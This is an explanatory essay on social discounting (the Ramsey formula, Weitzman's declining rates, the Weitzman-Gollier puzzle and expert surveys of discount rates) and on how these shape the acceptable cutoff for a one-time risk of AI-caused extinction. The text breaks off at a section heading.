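# Declining discount rates and how much risk of AI catastrophe to accept

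## What does a discount rate do, and what is an acceptable-risk cutoff?

A discount rate sets how much less a benefit or cost counts in a decision for each year it lies in the future. Governments use one to judge whether a railway or a flood barrier is worth its price, and economists have begun to use one to assess advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which might make everyone far richer but might also kill everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked when society should keep developing such a technology and when it should stop. He noted that an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to be dangerous.

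Extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, while much of the gain from AI might arrive within decades. How much AI risk to accept therefore depends on how much weight the distant future gets, and nobody knows the right weight. *Declining Discount Rates* (Cropper, Freeman and colleagues, 2014) explains that this uncertainty itself affects the discount rate, because averaging over the rates that might be correct produces an effective rate that falls with time.

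### The discount factor

The discount factor for a date t years from now is the most consumption society should be willing to give up today to gain one unit of consumption on that date. Greaves defines it this way in *Discounting for climate change*, a survey she published in 2017 as *Discounting for Public Policy*. Consumption here includes clean air and safety as well as goods like rice and books. The discount rate is how fast the factor shrinks as the date gets further away. At a constant rate r, the factor equals e^(-rt).

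Small differences in r have very large effects on value over a century. A benefit of £1 million that arrives in 100 years is worth about £368,000 today at a rate of 1 percent, £50,000 at 3 percent and £6,700 at 5 percent. A small error in r therefore matters more the further away the benefit is. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent study for the British finance ministry, gives the example of an analyst who discounts at 3 percent when the true rate is 2.7 percent. The analyst undervalues a benefit ten years away by about 3 percent, one a century away by 25 percent, and one two centuries away by 44 percent.

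In his 2007 climate review for the British government, Nicholas Stern used a discount rate of 1.4 percent and called for strong early action, while the American economist William Nordhaus used 5 percent and favoured much less action. Greaves attributes their disagreement almost entirely to the difference in discount rates.

### The Ramsey formula

To choose a discount rate, many economists start from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, who asked in 1928 how much a nation ought to save. The formula is written from the standpoint of a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses for everyone by adding up expected welfare.

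The planner considers a tiny trade: take ε units of consumption from people today and give one unit to people at date t. Write u(c) for the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets from consumption c, and u′(c) for the extra utility from one more unit. Cropper and colleagues derive the formula by asking when the trade leaves total welfare unchanged, which happens when

u′(c₀) × ε = e^(-ρt) × u′(c_t).

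Here ρ (rho) is the utility discount rate, the rate at which future wellbeing itself loses weight. The value of an extra unit also falls as people grow richer, and the curvature γ (gamma) measures how quickly: a 1 percent rise in consumption lowers it by about γ percent. If consumption per person grows at a rate g, the right-hand side shrinks at the rate ρ + γg, and ε has to shrink with it. So the consumption discount rate is

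r = ρ + γg.

Freeman and Groom recommend a utility rate of 0.5 percent, a curvature of 1.25 and growth of 1.5 percent for Britain. These give a discount rate of 0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 = 2.375 percent, before any allowance for risk. Over a century, the utility rate alone would reduce a benefit to about 61 percent of its present weight. By then, consumption per person would be about four and a half times higher, so an extra pound would be worth about 15 percent of what it is worth to people now. Multiplying the two percentages gives a discount factor of roughly 9 percent, and most of that discounting reflects the recipients' expected wealth.

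The same split helps explain the dispute over climate discount rates. Stern's 1.4 percent was a utility rate of 0.1 percent plus a curvature of 1 times growth of 1.3 percent. Nordhaus's 5 percent was a utility rate of 1 percent plus a curvature of 2 times growth of 2 percent. The utility rate accounts for only 0.9 of the 3.6 percentage points between them, and the rest comes from curvature and growth.

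The growth rate g refers to consumption per person, not output. Kelleher and Wagner (2018), in *Ramsey discounting calls for subtracting climate damages from economic growth rates*, criticised the US National Academies for using output growth even though climate damage makes the two differ. In their illustration with severe warming, the correction lowered the rate only from 3.04 to 2.97 percent, but it raised the estimated cost of a ton of carbon dioxide by more than 3 percent.

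### Discounting utility and discounting consumption

Both ρ and r are percentages per year, and people who argue about "the discount rate" do not always say which they mean. Someone who thinks a person's wellbeing matters equally in every century will set ρ at zero, but can still discount consumption at the rate γg, because an extra pound helps people less as they get richer.

The case for a zero utility rate is impartiality. Greaves argues that the value of curing someone's headache surely does not depend on which year it is, and Ramsey called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". But Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under plausible-looking conditions, a zero rate would oblige the present generation to save more than two thirds of its income for people who will be richer anyway. Defenders of a zero rate reply that the problem may be the utility function. If the function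 is more strongly curved, gains to richer people count for less, so the present generation has to save less.

Freeman and Groom test both positions with the example of a hospital. In an economy without growth or risk, a planner whose ρ is zero is indifferent between a hospital today and an identical one in a thousand years, which seems odd for a health ministry. At 0.5 percent, one hospital today is worth about two in 140 years, and they admit that the choice between those also looks obvious. They keep 0.5 percent as a judgement and concede that there is no unique value to estimate.

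Another reason to discount utility, unrelated to impatience, is that future people may never exist. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, treats extinction as one of a wider class of events after which today's decision makes no difference, and argues that a planner may discount for the probability of such events. This rate is based on the planner's beliefs about what will happen, so a planner who uses it can still care equally about every generation.

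### Why the consumption rate cannot price extinction

The Ramsey formula assumes a trade so small that it leaves everyone about as rich as before, so Greaves limits the formula to marginal projects. *What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?* similarly objects that the growth term suits only very small changes in individual wealth, and so does not fit most of the intergenerational cases to which economists apply it.

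Freeman and Groom show that the Ramsey formula becomes less accurate as a project grows. In their example, consumption is £25,000 per person, grows at 2 percent a year, and will reach £30,535 in ten years. With a utility rate of 0.5 percent and a curvature of 2, the Ramsey rate is 4.5 percent, which gives almost exactly the right price for a project that adds £1 per person in the tenth year. If the project were 10,000 times larger, it would add nearly a third to consumption that year, and the formula would value it at about £6,380 per person today. Comparing welfare with and without the project shows that each person should pay at most about £4,030, which corresponds to a discount rate of 9.09 percent. The formula's figure is too high because each extra pound is worth less to people the project has already made richer, and because paying for the project makes people today poorer.

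This hardly matters for ordinary public spending. At a curvature of 2, a project must add more than 5.6 percent to future consumption before the formula overstates its value by a tenth. Few government projects come near that threshold, but an AI that multiplied incomes would far exceed it.

Extinction also raises a different kind of difficulty. The formula compares the value of a unit of consumption for people today with its value for people later, so it assumes that the later people exist. Mintz-Woo lists identical populations among the formula's strong assumptions. If humanity ends, nobody is left to value an extra unit. The loss is then all of the utility, u(c), in every later year, and marginal utility, u′(c), doesn't measure how large that loss is.

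The remedy is to compare entire futures. For each one, the planner takes the utility of a person's life in each year, multiplies it by the number of people alive, discounts it at ρ, and adds up all the years:

U = ∫ e^(-ρt) × N_t × u(c_t) dt,

where N_t is the population at time t. The consumption rate r does not appear. Growth and curvature still count, but they now work through u(c_t). Freeman and Groom recommend explicit welfare analysis of this general sort for transformational projects.

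They also warn that calculating expected welfare requires probabilities, which may be impossible to assign meaningfully to catastrophic AI, nuclear war or asteroid strikes. But they also complain that analysts too often claim this kind of uncertainty when the probabilities are merely hard to estimate.

### Utility with and without a ceiling

To add up whole futures the planner has to know how good it is to be alive at all, a question that small trades never raise. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero and uses the function

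u(c) = ū + c^(1-γ) / (1-γ) when γ differs from 1, and u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

The constant ū makes the utility of living positive. Without it, every life would count as worse than death when the curvature γ is above 1, because the second term is then negative. As consumption rises, that term shrinks towards zero, so utility approaches its upper bound, ū, without reaching it. When γ = 1, utility is logarithmic and rises slowly without limit.

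Jones sets ū using the value of a year of life. American estimates put the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, at around $10 million for a 40-year-old with perhaps 40 years to live, or about $250,000 per year. Consumption per person in the United States today is around $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption. This ratio, v(c), equals u(c) / (u′(c) × c). Someone who counted only lost consumption when valuing extinction would be setting v at 1, and would understate the loss of a year of life at today's living standards about sixfold.

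With today's consumption set at 1, the function gives the following utilities for a year of life. The unit is a year of today's consumption at its present value to the consumer. The 1.25 column uses the curvature that Freeman and Groom recommend, though they chose it for public projects, not gambles with extinction.

| Consumption, as a multiple of today's | γ = 1 | γ = 1.25 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
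| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.64 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 7.75 | 6.90 | 6.50 |
| 100 | 10.61 | 8.74 | 6.99 | 6.50 |
| Without limit | No ceiling | 10.00 | 7.00 | 6.50 |

If the curvature of the utility function, γ, is 2, infinite wealth would improve a year of life by only a sixth, so a planner would gain little from riches compared with what extinction would take away. The value of a life-year, v, also rises with income, at a rate that depends heavily on γ. For v to rise from 6 to 10, consumption must grow about 55-fold at γ = 1, but only by 57 percent at γ = 2. Richer societies, and richer people within them, should therefore be warier of the gamble.

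### One-time risks, yearly hazards and the cutoff

A statement such as "the risk is 1 percent" is incomplete unless we know whether the 1 percent recurs. A yearly hazard applies each year to whoever has survived so far. Jones gives the example of 1 percent a year for 40 years, which leaves a 67 percent chance of survival and about a one-in-three chance of extinction. Freeman and Groom calculate that over a century, a hazard of 0.1 percent a year gives a total risk of 9.5 percent, and a hazard of 1 percent a year gives 63 percent. A one-time risk arises only once, and those who survive it face no more danger from that source.

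For the decision on AI, Jones uses a one-time risk in the richer of his two models. Humanity adopts the technology, and with probability δ (delta) everyone dies at once. Let U(without) be the total welfare of the future without AI, and U(with) the total if humanity adopts AI and survives. Extinction contributes zero, so the expected welfare from adoption is (1 - δ) × U(with). The planner should adopt AI if

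U(without) < (1 - δ) × U(with).

The risk at which the two sides are equal is the cutoff:

δ* = 1 - U(without) / U(with).

The cutoff, δ*, is the gain from successful AI as a share of everything humanity would have if AI succeeded. A planner goes ahead if they believe the actual risk is below δ* and refuses if they believe it is higher. Calculating δ* doesn't require an estimate of the actual risk.

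The rule depends on how the planner weighs deaths. For this planner, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person faces the same odds in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people would find the first much worse, and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs.

As a simple example of the rule, suppose population is constant, consumption would stay at today's level forever without AI, and successful AI would immediately and permanently multiply consumption by ten. From the table, the cutoff at γ = 1 is 1 - 6/8.30, or about 28 percent. It falls to 23 percent at γ = 1.25, 13 percent at γ = 2, and under 8 percent at γ = 3. Jones's cutoffs, which allow for growth and longer lives, range from about 1 percent to more than 90 percent.

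The utility discount rate, ρ, has no effect in this simple case. Utility is constant over time within each future, so discounting divides both totals by ρ, and ρ cancels from the ratio. It no longer cancels when the futures differ in their timing, for example if people would have grown richer without AI but more slowly, or if AI also lowers death rates and so changes how many people are alive later. A change in ρ then alters U(with) and U(without) in different proportions, which changes the acceptable risk.

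## Why does uncertainty about the discount rate make it fall with time?

Suppose a planner knows only that the right discount rate is either 1 percent or 5 percent a year, with equal odds, and will never change. The earlier example of £1 million in 100 years is then worth either £368,000 or £6,700 today, and the average of those values is £187,000. That is nearly four times the £50,000 the planner would get by discounting at the average rate of 3 percent, which is certainly not the right rate.

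Weitzman (1998) argued in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* that the larger figure is the right one. A planner who must decide before learning the rate should care about the expected present value of the benefit, and present value is proportional to the discount factor. So the planner should average the discount factors and then calculate the rate from that average. The average factor here is 0.187. The single known rate that would give the same factor, called the certainty-equivalent rate, is 1.675 percent.

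Weitzman's result is about the return on capital, which he thought nobody could predict a century ahead. A technology as hard to imagine now as the computer once was might bring very fast growth, or people might be disappointed and living in a crowded, polluted world. He also assumed that the investment is small compared with the world economy and that its payoff does not depend on how well the economy does. His result therefore applies to the consumption rate, r, and to the small projects that the Ramsey formula suits, although any rate can be averaged in the same way, including the utility rate ρ.

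### How the lowest rate comes to dominate

The certainty-equivalent rate for a date t years away, R(t), solves

e^(-R(t)t) = p₁e^(-r₁t) + p₂e^(-r₂t) + …,

where p₁ is the probability that the rate is r₁, and so on. R(t) is an average over the whole period from today to year t. The forward rate, F(t), is the rate at which the average discount factor is shrinking in year t itself. It equals

F(t) = w₁(t)r₁ + w₂(t)r₂ + …,

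where each weight w is the share of the average discount factor that comes from that candidate rate. For rates of 1 and 5 percent with equal odds, the figures are as follows.

| Years from now | Average discount factor | Certainty-equivalent rate | Forward rate | Share of the factor from the 1 percent case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.756 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 60% |
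| 50 | 0.344 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 88% |
| 100 | 0.187 | 1.7% | 1.1% | 98% |
| 200 | 0.068 | 1.3% | 1.0% | Over 99.9% |

A pound discounted for a century is worth less than a penny at 5 percent but 37 pence at 1 percent. Almost all of the expected value then comes from the 1 percent case, so the forward rate at year 100, the rate at which expected value is falling, is only 1.07 percent a year. The certainty-equivalent rate is higher because it includes the early decades, when the 5 percent case still contributed more to the expected value.

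Weitzman proves that the same happens with any list of candidates. The weight on a higher rate, relative to the weight on the lowest, shrinks at a rate equal to the difference between the two rates, so it approaches zero however probable the higher rate was at the start. The forward rate therefore approaches the lowest rate that has any chance of being right. How fast it falls at any moment depends on the variance of the candidate rates, calculated with the current weights. In the example, it falls by 0.04 percentage points a year at first, but by only 0.003 points a year after a century, because little of the remaining value then depends on the higher rate.

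High possible rates therefore have little influence on values far in the future. Cropper and colleagues consider a case where the rate is either 1 or 7 percent. The mean is 4 percent, one point higher than when the rate is either 1 or 5 percent, but the certainty-equivalent rate at 100 years is 1.69 percent, almost the same as in the 1 or 5 percent case.

The limit does not depend on how likely the lowest rate is, but the time needed to get near it does. If the 1 percent rate had only a one in ten chance, the certainty-equivalent rate at 100 years would be 3.15 percent and the forward rate 1.57 percent. Over longer periods, though, even a very unlikely rate can have a large effect. Weitzman requires only that no rate be negative, so a planner may include zero. If the planner gives zero a 1 percent chance and splits the rest equally between rates of 1 and 5 percent, the forward rate at 100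 years barely changes, but by year 400 it is below half a percent, less than half what it would be if zero were excluded.

Weitzman wanted to explain a common unease about constant discounting. At a constant 3 percent, a catastrophe 400 years away counts for only a twentieth as much as one 300 years away, though hardly anyone feels that the extra century matters so much. If the forward rate over that century is 1 percent, the later catastrophe counts for more than a third as much. Discounting over the nearer future can still be heavy. If everyone knew that the rate would be 3 percent for the next 50 years and was uncertain only about the rate after that, those 50 years alone would reduce every later benefit to 22 percent of its value.

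### A formula for a spread of rates

Two candidates make the arithmetic easy, but real uncertainty covers a range. Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, used a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve that allows only positive rates, and fitted it to the answers of 2,160 economists. If the mean of the distribution is μ and its variance is σ², the average discount factor is

(1 + tσ²/μ)^(-μ²/σ²),

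and the forward rate is

F(t) = μ / (1 + tσ²/μ).

With a mean of 4 percent and a standard deviation of 3 percent, σ²/μ is 0.0009/0.04, or 0.0225 per year. The forward rate starts at 4 percent and falls to 1.9 percent at year 50, 1.2 percent at year 100 and 0.7 percent at year 200. A benefit a century away is worth nearly seven times as much as it would be at a constant 4 percent. The decline depends heavily on the amount of uncertainty. With a standard deviation of 1 percent, the forward rate at year 100 would still be 3.2 percent. In either case the rate eventually approaches zero, because a gamma distribution gives some probability to rates close to zero.

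*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) derives the same formula for an animal or person who faces an unknown yearly risk of losing a reward. When the mean μ of that risk equals its standard deviation, the discount factor becomes 1/(1 + μt), the hyperbolic function that psychologists often use to describe impatience.

A gamma distribution can describe one person's uncertainty about a single correct rate, or a population whose members want different rates. These are different problems with the same formula. Dong, Tol and Wang (2025) studied the second in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*. They used survey answers from 79,273 people in 76 countries to estimate each person's utility discount rate and curvature, then calculated the social cost of carbon, the harm from emitting one more tonne, for each person. The average was $30.50 per tonne of carbon, whereas calculating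 it once from everyone's average preferences gave $5.40.

The median person's figure was only $7, so a patient minority accounts for much of the difference. Dong and colleagues find this intuitive, because people with high discount rates have almost no stake in the distant future. But someone who discounts at 5 percent may think that the present generation should pay less, and that view is not a mistake that averaging should correct. A rule that gives it almost no weight needs a defence based on fairness, which probability theory cannot provide.

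### Averaging future values gives the opposite answer

*Maximizing the expected net future value as an alternative strategy* (Gollier 2003) applies Weitzman's argument to future values instead of present values. The planner calculates what the project's cost would be worth if it were invested in the capital market until the benefit arrives. After 100 years, £1 grows to £2.72 at 1 percent or £148.41 at 5 percent. The average is £75.57, which corresponds to a known return of 4.3 percent a year.

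Calculated this way, the rate rises with time. In the example, it is 3.2 percent at ten years and 3.9 percent at 50 years, and it eventually approaches 5 percent, the highest candidate rate. This happens because compound growth makes the high-return case dominate the average of future values, just as compound discounting makes the low-return case dominate the average of present values.

The two rules can give opposite results for the same project. Suppose a project costs £1 now and will certainly pay £20 in 100 years. Its expected present value is £3.75, well above its cost, so it passes the first rule. But £1 invested in the capital market would grow to an average of £75.57 over the same period, so the project fails the second rule. Economists call this the Weitzman-Gollier puzzle.

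Gollier did not conclude that discount rates should rise. "I believe that we are both wrong", he wrote, because neither rule starts from what people want. He pointed out that a planner could just as well average the rates of return, which would give a constant 3 percent. He also noted that the two rules put the risk on different people. When the planner averages present values, the present generation guarantees its descendants a fixed sum and bears the risk that providing it will be expensive. When the planner averages future values, the present generation sets aside a fixed amount and its descendants receive whatever it becomes. He thought that settling the matter required deciding who should bear which risk.

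### What a pound is worth in each future

Both rules count pounds without asking how much the people who receive them need them. Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, correct this in a model where a planner chooses a project just before everyone learns the return on capital, which then never changes. Once people know the return, they adjust their saving until a pound consumed today is worth exactly as much to them as the same pound invested and consumed later:

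u′(c₀) = e^(-ρt) × u′(c_t) × e^(rt).

If the return r is high, the value of an extra pound at the later date, u′(c_t), must be low. High returns encourage people to save, so consumption grows quickly, and people in the future are rich and gain little from another pound.

The equation also applies to the £1 left in the capital market for 100 years. If a pound today is worth the same to people whichever return turns out to be right, the equation implies that a pound in year 100 is worth about 55 times less in the 5 percent case than in the 1 percent case, so the £148 would go to people who hardly needed it. Allowing for this changes the weights from 50 percent on each case to about 98.2 percent on the low return and 1.8 percent on the high one. The average future value falls from £75.57 to £5.34.

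Weitzman's rule requires the same payoff, because £5.34 in 100 years, multiplied by the average discount factor of 0.187, equals £1 today. The project that pays £20 therefore passes both tests. Gollier and Weitzman prove that the two methods always agree once each case is weighted by marginal utility as well as probability, and that the resulting rate falls towards the lowest candidate rate.

The assumption that a pound today is worth the same in both cases holds when utility is logarithmic, with a curvature of 1. People then consume the same share of their wealth today whatever the return, and Weitzman's original formula is exactly right. With a higher curvature, people who learn that returns are high consume more straight away, because they expect to be rich. A pound today is therefore worth less to them, so the high-return case gets less weight from the beginning.

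This second adjustment can be large. In the two-rate example, a curvature of 2 and a utility rate of 0.5 percent change the starting weights from 50 percent each to about 93 percent on the lower rate and 7 percent on the higher. The discount rate then starts at 1.3 percent instead of 3 percent, and the £1 million in 100 years is worth about £342,000 instead of £187,000. The rate still falls over time, but most of the reduction is there from the start. *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman 2009) applies the same kind of weights to Weitzman's gamma formula.

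### What economists still dispute

Other economists solved the puzzle in different ways, some of which conflict. Hepburn and Groom (2007), in *Gamma discounting and expected net future value*, concluded that both rules were right because each uses a different valuation date. In their model, the rate falls as the benefit moves further away but rises as the valuation date moves later. This explains the contradiction but leaves open which date to use, as Freeman (2009) objected in *Yes, We Should Discount the Far-Distant Future at Its Lowest Possible Rate*.

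Freeman sided with Weitzman. The original puzzle concerned a planner who is indifferent to risk, so Freeman thought a solution should not depend on risk aversion. His planner is also indifferent to risk, but prefers consumption to be spread evenly over time. That preference alone makes a pound worth less in futures where returns are high. In his model, averaging present values always gives the right decision, while averaging future values can lead the planner to reject projects that would make people better off.

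Freeman adds an argument about ignorance. Suppose two investors put the same amount into the same government bills for 100 years. Both have unbiased forecasts of the return, but one forecast has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and the other of 2. If the errors follow a bell curve, the first investor's expected future value is typically 1.6 times too high and the second's 7.4 times, even though both will end up with the same money. Freeman takes this as a sign that something is wrong with averaging future values. But ignorance inflates the average discount factor by exactly the same proportion, so the argument succeeds only if what we know today may properly affect a present value but not a future payoff. Freeman believes this, but someone who favours averaging future values need not.

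In *Discounting the Long-Distant Future*, Buchholz and Schumacher (2008) called Weitzman's use of present values questionable, but found that a plausible degree of risk aversion still justifies a falling discount rate.

Traeger (2012), in *What's the Rate?*, thinks that Gollier and Weitzman hid something useful by making the two formulas agree. He objects that if the weights may change with time, they can support almost any discounting formula. He separates two kinds of uncertainty. When the growth of the whole economy is uncertain, a guaranteed payoff becomes more valuable the further away it is, because it might arrive in a poor world, and this gives Weitzman's falling rate. When the project's own return is uncertain and unrelated to the rest of the economy, its expected payoff grows at a rising rate, because high returns compound. A safe project would then have to earn Gollier's rising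 rate to match it.

If a public research programme might return 1 or 5 percent a year for reasons specific to it, a safe alternative lasting 100 years would need to return 4.3 percent a year to be equally attractive. That figure measures the value of the programme and doesn't justify discounting a guaranteed benefit at 4.3 percent. Traeger points out that uncertainty about the discount rate and uncertainty about a project's return both make long-term investment more attractive, even though the first lowers the discount rate and the second raises the equivalent safe return.

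Gollier (2016), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, found that no social preference of the usual kind, which adds up discounted expected utility, supports Weitzman's rule in general. The rule can still be exact in special cases, such as logarithmic utility when the return becomes known at once and never changes. A government that simply averages discount factors is therefore using an approximation. This criticism weakens the case for any particular schedule of rates more than the case for a falling rate, because the schedule depends on the curvature of utility and on how the uncertainty unfolds.

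### The uncertainty has to last

All these results assume that a high or low rate will last for a long time. Suppose instead that a new coin toss set the rate at 1 or 5 percent each year. Over a century the high and low years would largely cancel out, and the average discount factor would be 0.051 instead of 0.187. The certainty-equivalent rate would be 2.98 percent whether the benefit came next year or in a thousand years, because uncertainty makes the rate fall with time only if it carries over from one year to the next.

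Real interest rates lie somewhere between these extremes. Cropper and colleagues model each year's departure from the long-run average as the previous year's departure multiplied by a constant, *a*, plus a new shock. If *a* is below 1, the rate drifts back towards its average. If *a* equals 1, the rate follows a random walk, and each shock changes it permanently.

The difference is large over a century. If a rate starts at 4 percent and follows a random walk, with shocks that have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points a year, the forward rate is half a point lower after 50 years and two points lower after 100. (The calculation stops making sense soon afterwards, because the model allows negative rates.) With the same shocks but a equal to 0.9, the forward rate never falls by more than about 0.02 points.

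Newell and Pizer examined two centuries of American interest rates in *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000; journal version 2003) to find out which description fits better. Under their random-walk model, a forward rate that starts at 4 percent falls to 2 percent after 100 years, 1 percent after 200 and 0.5 percent after 300. A benefit 400 years away is then worth more than 40,000 times as much as it would be at a constant 4 percent. The expected value of climate policy, whose benefits arrive sooner, almost doubles.

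Newell and Pizer could not tell from the historical record whether the rate follows a random walk or slowly returns to its average. They preferred the random walk, and Cropper and colleagues also report that it fits the American data better. Later researchers got a better fit from more flexible models. Two hundred years is a short record for deciding whether a shock lasts for centuries, so the steep fall in these estimates depends partly on the choice of model.

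Weitzman argued that the certainty-equivalent rate falls over time even if rates return to an average, because nobody knows exactly what that average is. Even if yearly shocks fade quickly, an error in estimating the average does not cancel out over time. This is a strong reason to expect some decline, but how large the decline should be depends on how wide a range of long-run averages the planner takes seriously.

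Kenneth Arrow led a panel of prominent economists, including Gollier and Weitzman, that reviewed the question for American regulators. In *Should Governments Use a Declining Discount Rate in Project Analysis?* (2014), the panel judged the arguments for a falling rate compelling and urged the regulators to consider it seriously. The panel's argument depends on future rates being positively correlated over time and on the analyst being able to assign probabilities to them. Cropper and colleagues, several of whom sat on the panel, went a little further and called falling rates for risk-free projects "well established". But they warned that the schedules vary greatly with the estimation method, and that some fall so slowly that they give almost the same results as a constant rate.

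## What do expert surveys say about the discount rate and about AI risk?

A planner who averages over the discount rates that might be right needs a list of candidate rates and a weight for each. Interest rates can supply candidates for the consumption discount rate, but no market price shows how much the wellbeing of a distant generation ought to count. Economists have therefore surveyed other economists and, more recently, philosophers.

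### One number from each of 2,160 economists

Weitzman based his gamma distribution on an email survey of economists with doctorates. He asked them what real interest rate to use when discounting the expected costs and benefits of projects to limit climate change. The 2,160 answers ranged from -3 to 27 percent, with a mean of 3.96 percent, a median of 3 percent and a standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points.

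Weitzman's email invited quick answers. Its wording included "gut feeling" and "off the top of your head", as Freeman and Groom (2014) point out in *Positively gamma discounting*. The question was also ambiguous, because an economist could answer it by predicting interest rates or by judging what people today owe future generations, and Weitzman did not ask which.

Pooling such answers can also give a few people enormous influence. Suppose a planner averaged all 2,160 discount factors, including one from a single person who answered -3 percent. After 400 years, that person's factor would be about 163,000. Divided by 2,160, it alone would make £1 in 400 years worth at least £75 today. Weitzman's gamma distribution avoids this by leaving out negative rates, but that requires deciding whose answers to count.

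### Taking the rate apart

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, asked a smaller and more specialised group about each part of the discount rate. In 2014 they wrote to 627 people who had published on discounting in leading economics journals. They asked for global averages over more than 100 years and a discount rate suited to benefits already adjusted for risk. The 185 people who gave numbers included most of the panel that Arrow had led for the American regulators.

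| Question | Mean | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility discount rate, ρ | 1.10% | 0.50% | 0 to 8% |
| Curvature, γ | 1.35 | 1.00 | 0 to 5 |
| Growth of consumption per person, g | 1.70% | 1.60% | -2 to 5% |
| Risk-free interest rate | 2.38% | 2.00% | 0 to 6% |
| Recommended social discount rate | 2.27% | 2.00% | 0 to 10% |

The recommended rates are well below Weitzman's, and experts agree on them more than their range suggests. Over three quarters of the experts found 2 percent acceptable, and 92 percent would accept some rate between 1 and 3 percent. The 92 percent figure shows only weak agreement, since it includes people who would accept only 1 percent and people who would accept only 3 percent. About 68 percent gave a preferred rate between 1 and 3 percent.

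Most of the experts did not get their recommended rate from the Ramsey formula. When Drupp and colleagues put each expert's own values for ρ, γ and g into the formula, the average result was 3.48 percent, more than a percentage point above the average recommendation. The experts' written comments help explain the gap. Those who mentioned uncertainty recommended rates about 0.7 points lower than the others did, and those who mentioned the growing scarcity of nature recommended rates about one point lower.

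An analyst cannot infer someone's utility discount rate (ρ) from the social discount rate they recommend. In the survey, an extra percentage point on ρ was associated with an increase of only a third of a point in the recommended rate. A model of extinction discounts utility, so it has to use the survey's separate answers on ρ.

### How much should future wellbeing count?

Those answers vary widely. Zero was the most common, and 38 percent of the experts chose a rate between zero and 0.1 percent. Others gave much higher rates, which raised the mean to 1.1 percent. Drupp and colleagues concluded that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had been wrong to report a broad consensus on a rate at or near zero.

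Frikk Nesje, one of Drupp's co-authors, later led a survey of philosophers, which Freeman and Groom summarise in the technical annexes to their British review. The philosophers' median rate was zero and their mean was 0.9 percent, so here too a minority favoured substantial discounting. When they had to choose ρ and γ as a pair for a climate model, the median pair was 0.075 percent and 1.25. One respondent rejected both zero and positive rates, arguing that a zero rate gives almost no weight to the present generation even if it is the worst off, and that a positive rate treats generations unequally.

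With growth of 1.6 percent, the philosophers' pair gives a consumption discount rate of 2.08 percent and the economists' medians give 2.1 percent, so the two groups could agree about a flood barrier but would disagree sharply about human survival. If wellbeing and population stayed constant forever, the whole future would be worth 1/ρ years of present wellbeing, which is about 1,330 years at the philosophers' ρ, 200 at the economists' median and 91 at the economists' mean.

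The newest figures come from the survey that Freeman and Groom ran for their review in early 2026. They advertised it through social media, professional societies and university departments, and anyone could take part. Only 68 people gave a value for ρ.

| Group | Median ρ | Weight on wellbeing in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Economists in Drupp's survey | 0.5% | 61% |
| Philosophers in Nesje's survey | 0% | 100% |
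| British review, all 68 respondents | 0.5% | 61% |
| British review, 22 UK academics | 0.5% | 61% |
| British review, 17 people reached through social media | 0.25% | 78% |
| British review, 9 invited experts | 0.1% | 90% |

The overall median matches the one in Drupp's survey, but the match is weak confirmation. Respondents read in the introduction to the British questionnaire that the government currently used a ρ of 0.5 percent and a curvature of 1, and their median answers were exactly those values. They may have agreed with the values or simply stayed close to them. One respondent defended 0.5 percent because it was the median in Drupp's survey. The invited experts favoured a much lower rate, though there were only nine of them.

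Another problem is that a modeller who adds a separate extinction hazard to these answers may count part of the danger twice. Drupp's questionnaire asked for the "rate of societal pure time preference (or utility discount rate)", treating the two as the same, but a utility discount rate can also include an allowance for extinction. Stern's 0.1 percent was such an allowance, and one respondent to the British survey suggested doing the same.

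### Should risky projects have a different rate?

Drupp and his co-authors excluded project risk from their question, but Gollier, van der Ploeg and Zheng (2022) studied it in *The Discounting Premium Puzzle*. They invited 5,392 of the most highly ranked economists in a large research database to take a survey. Most of those invited did not specialise in discounting. Of the 948 who answered the first question, 76 percent wanted governments to adjust the discount rate for the risk of each project.

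The relevant risk is how a project's benefits move with the economy. A railway is most useful in a boom, when people need extra income less. A hospital may be most useful in a crisis such as a pandemic, so it works partly as insurance. The standard measure of this risk in finance is beta, the percentage by which a project's benefits rise when national income rises by 1 percent. Gollier and colleagues used American data to estimate a beta of 2.27 for rail transport and -0.32 for hospitals.

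The economists who favoured adjustment recommended average rates of 3.38 percent for railways, 2.79 percent for hospitals and 2.28 percent for climate projects, against a risk-free rate of 2.30 percent. The gap of 0.6 percentage points between railways and hospitals is smaller than their own forecasts imply. They expected shares to earn 2.4 points more than safe assets. If shares have a beta of 3, a figure the paper takes from earlier research, each unit of beta should add about 0.8 points to the discount rate, and the rates for railways and hospitals should differ by about 2.1 points. Yet 58 percent of these economists wanted the same rate for both.

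In the journal version of the paper, Gollier, van der Ploeg and Zheng (2023) suggest one explanation: respondents may think governments should base their attitude to risk on ethics and practical judgement, not on financial markets. Many may also have been unsure how to make the adjustment. Respondents' average familiarity with social discounting was only 3.9 on a scale from 0 to 10.

The economists who opposed adjusting for risk gave rates that averaged 2.53 percent for benefits 10 years away and 2.26 percent for benefits 100 years away, a fall of about a quarter of a point. Weitzman's gamma curve, as Freeman and Groom estimate it from his survey, falls by 1.3 points between the same two dates. Almost all of that decline comes from combining the answers of people who disagree, since Weitzman asked each of them for only one rate. In the British survey, 80 percent of respondents favoured making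 the rate depend on the horizon and 10 percent opposed it. At least one respondent thought the rate should rise with the horizon.

### Forecasts and values

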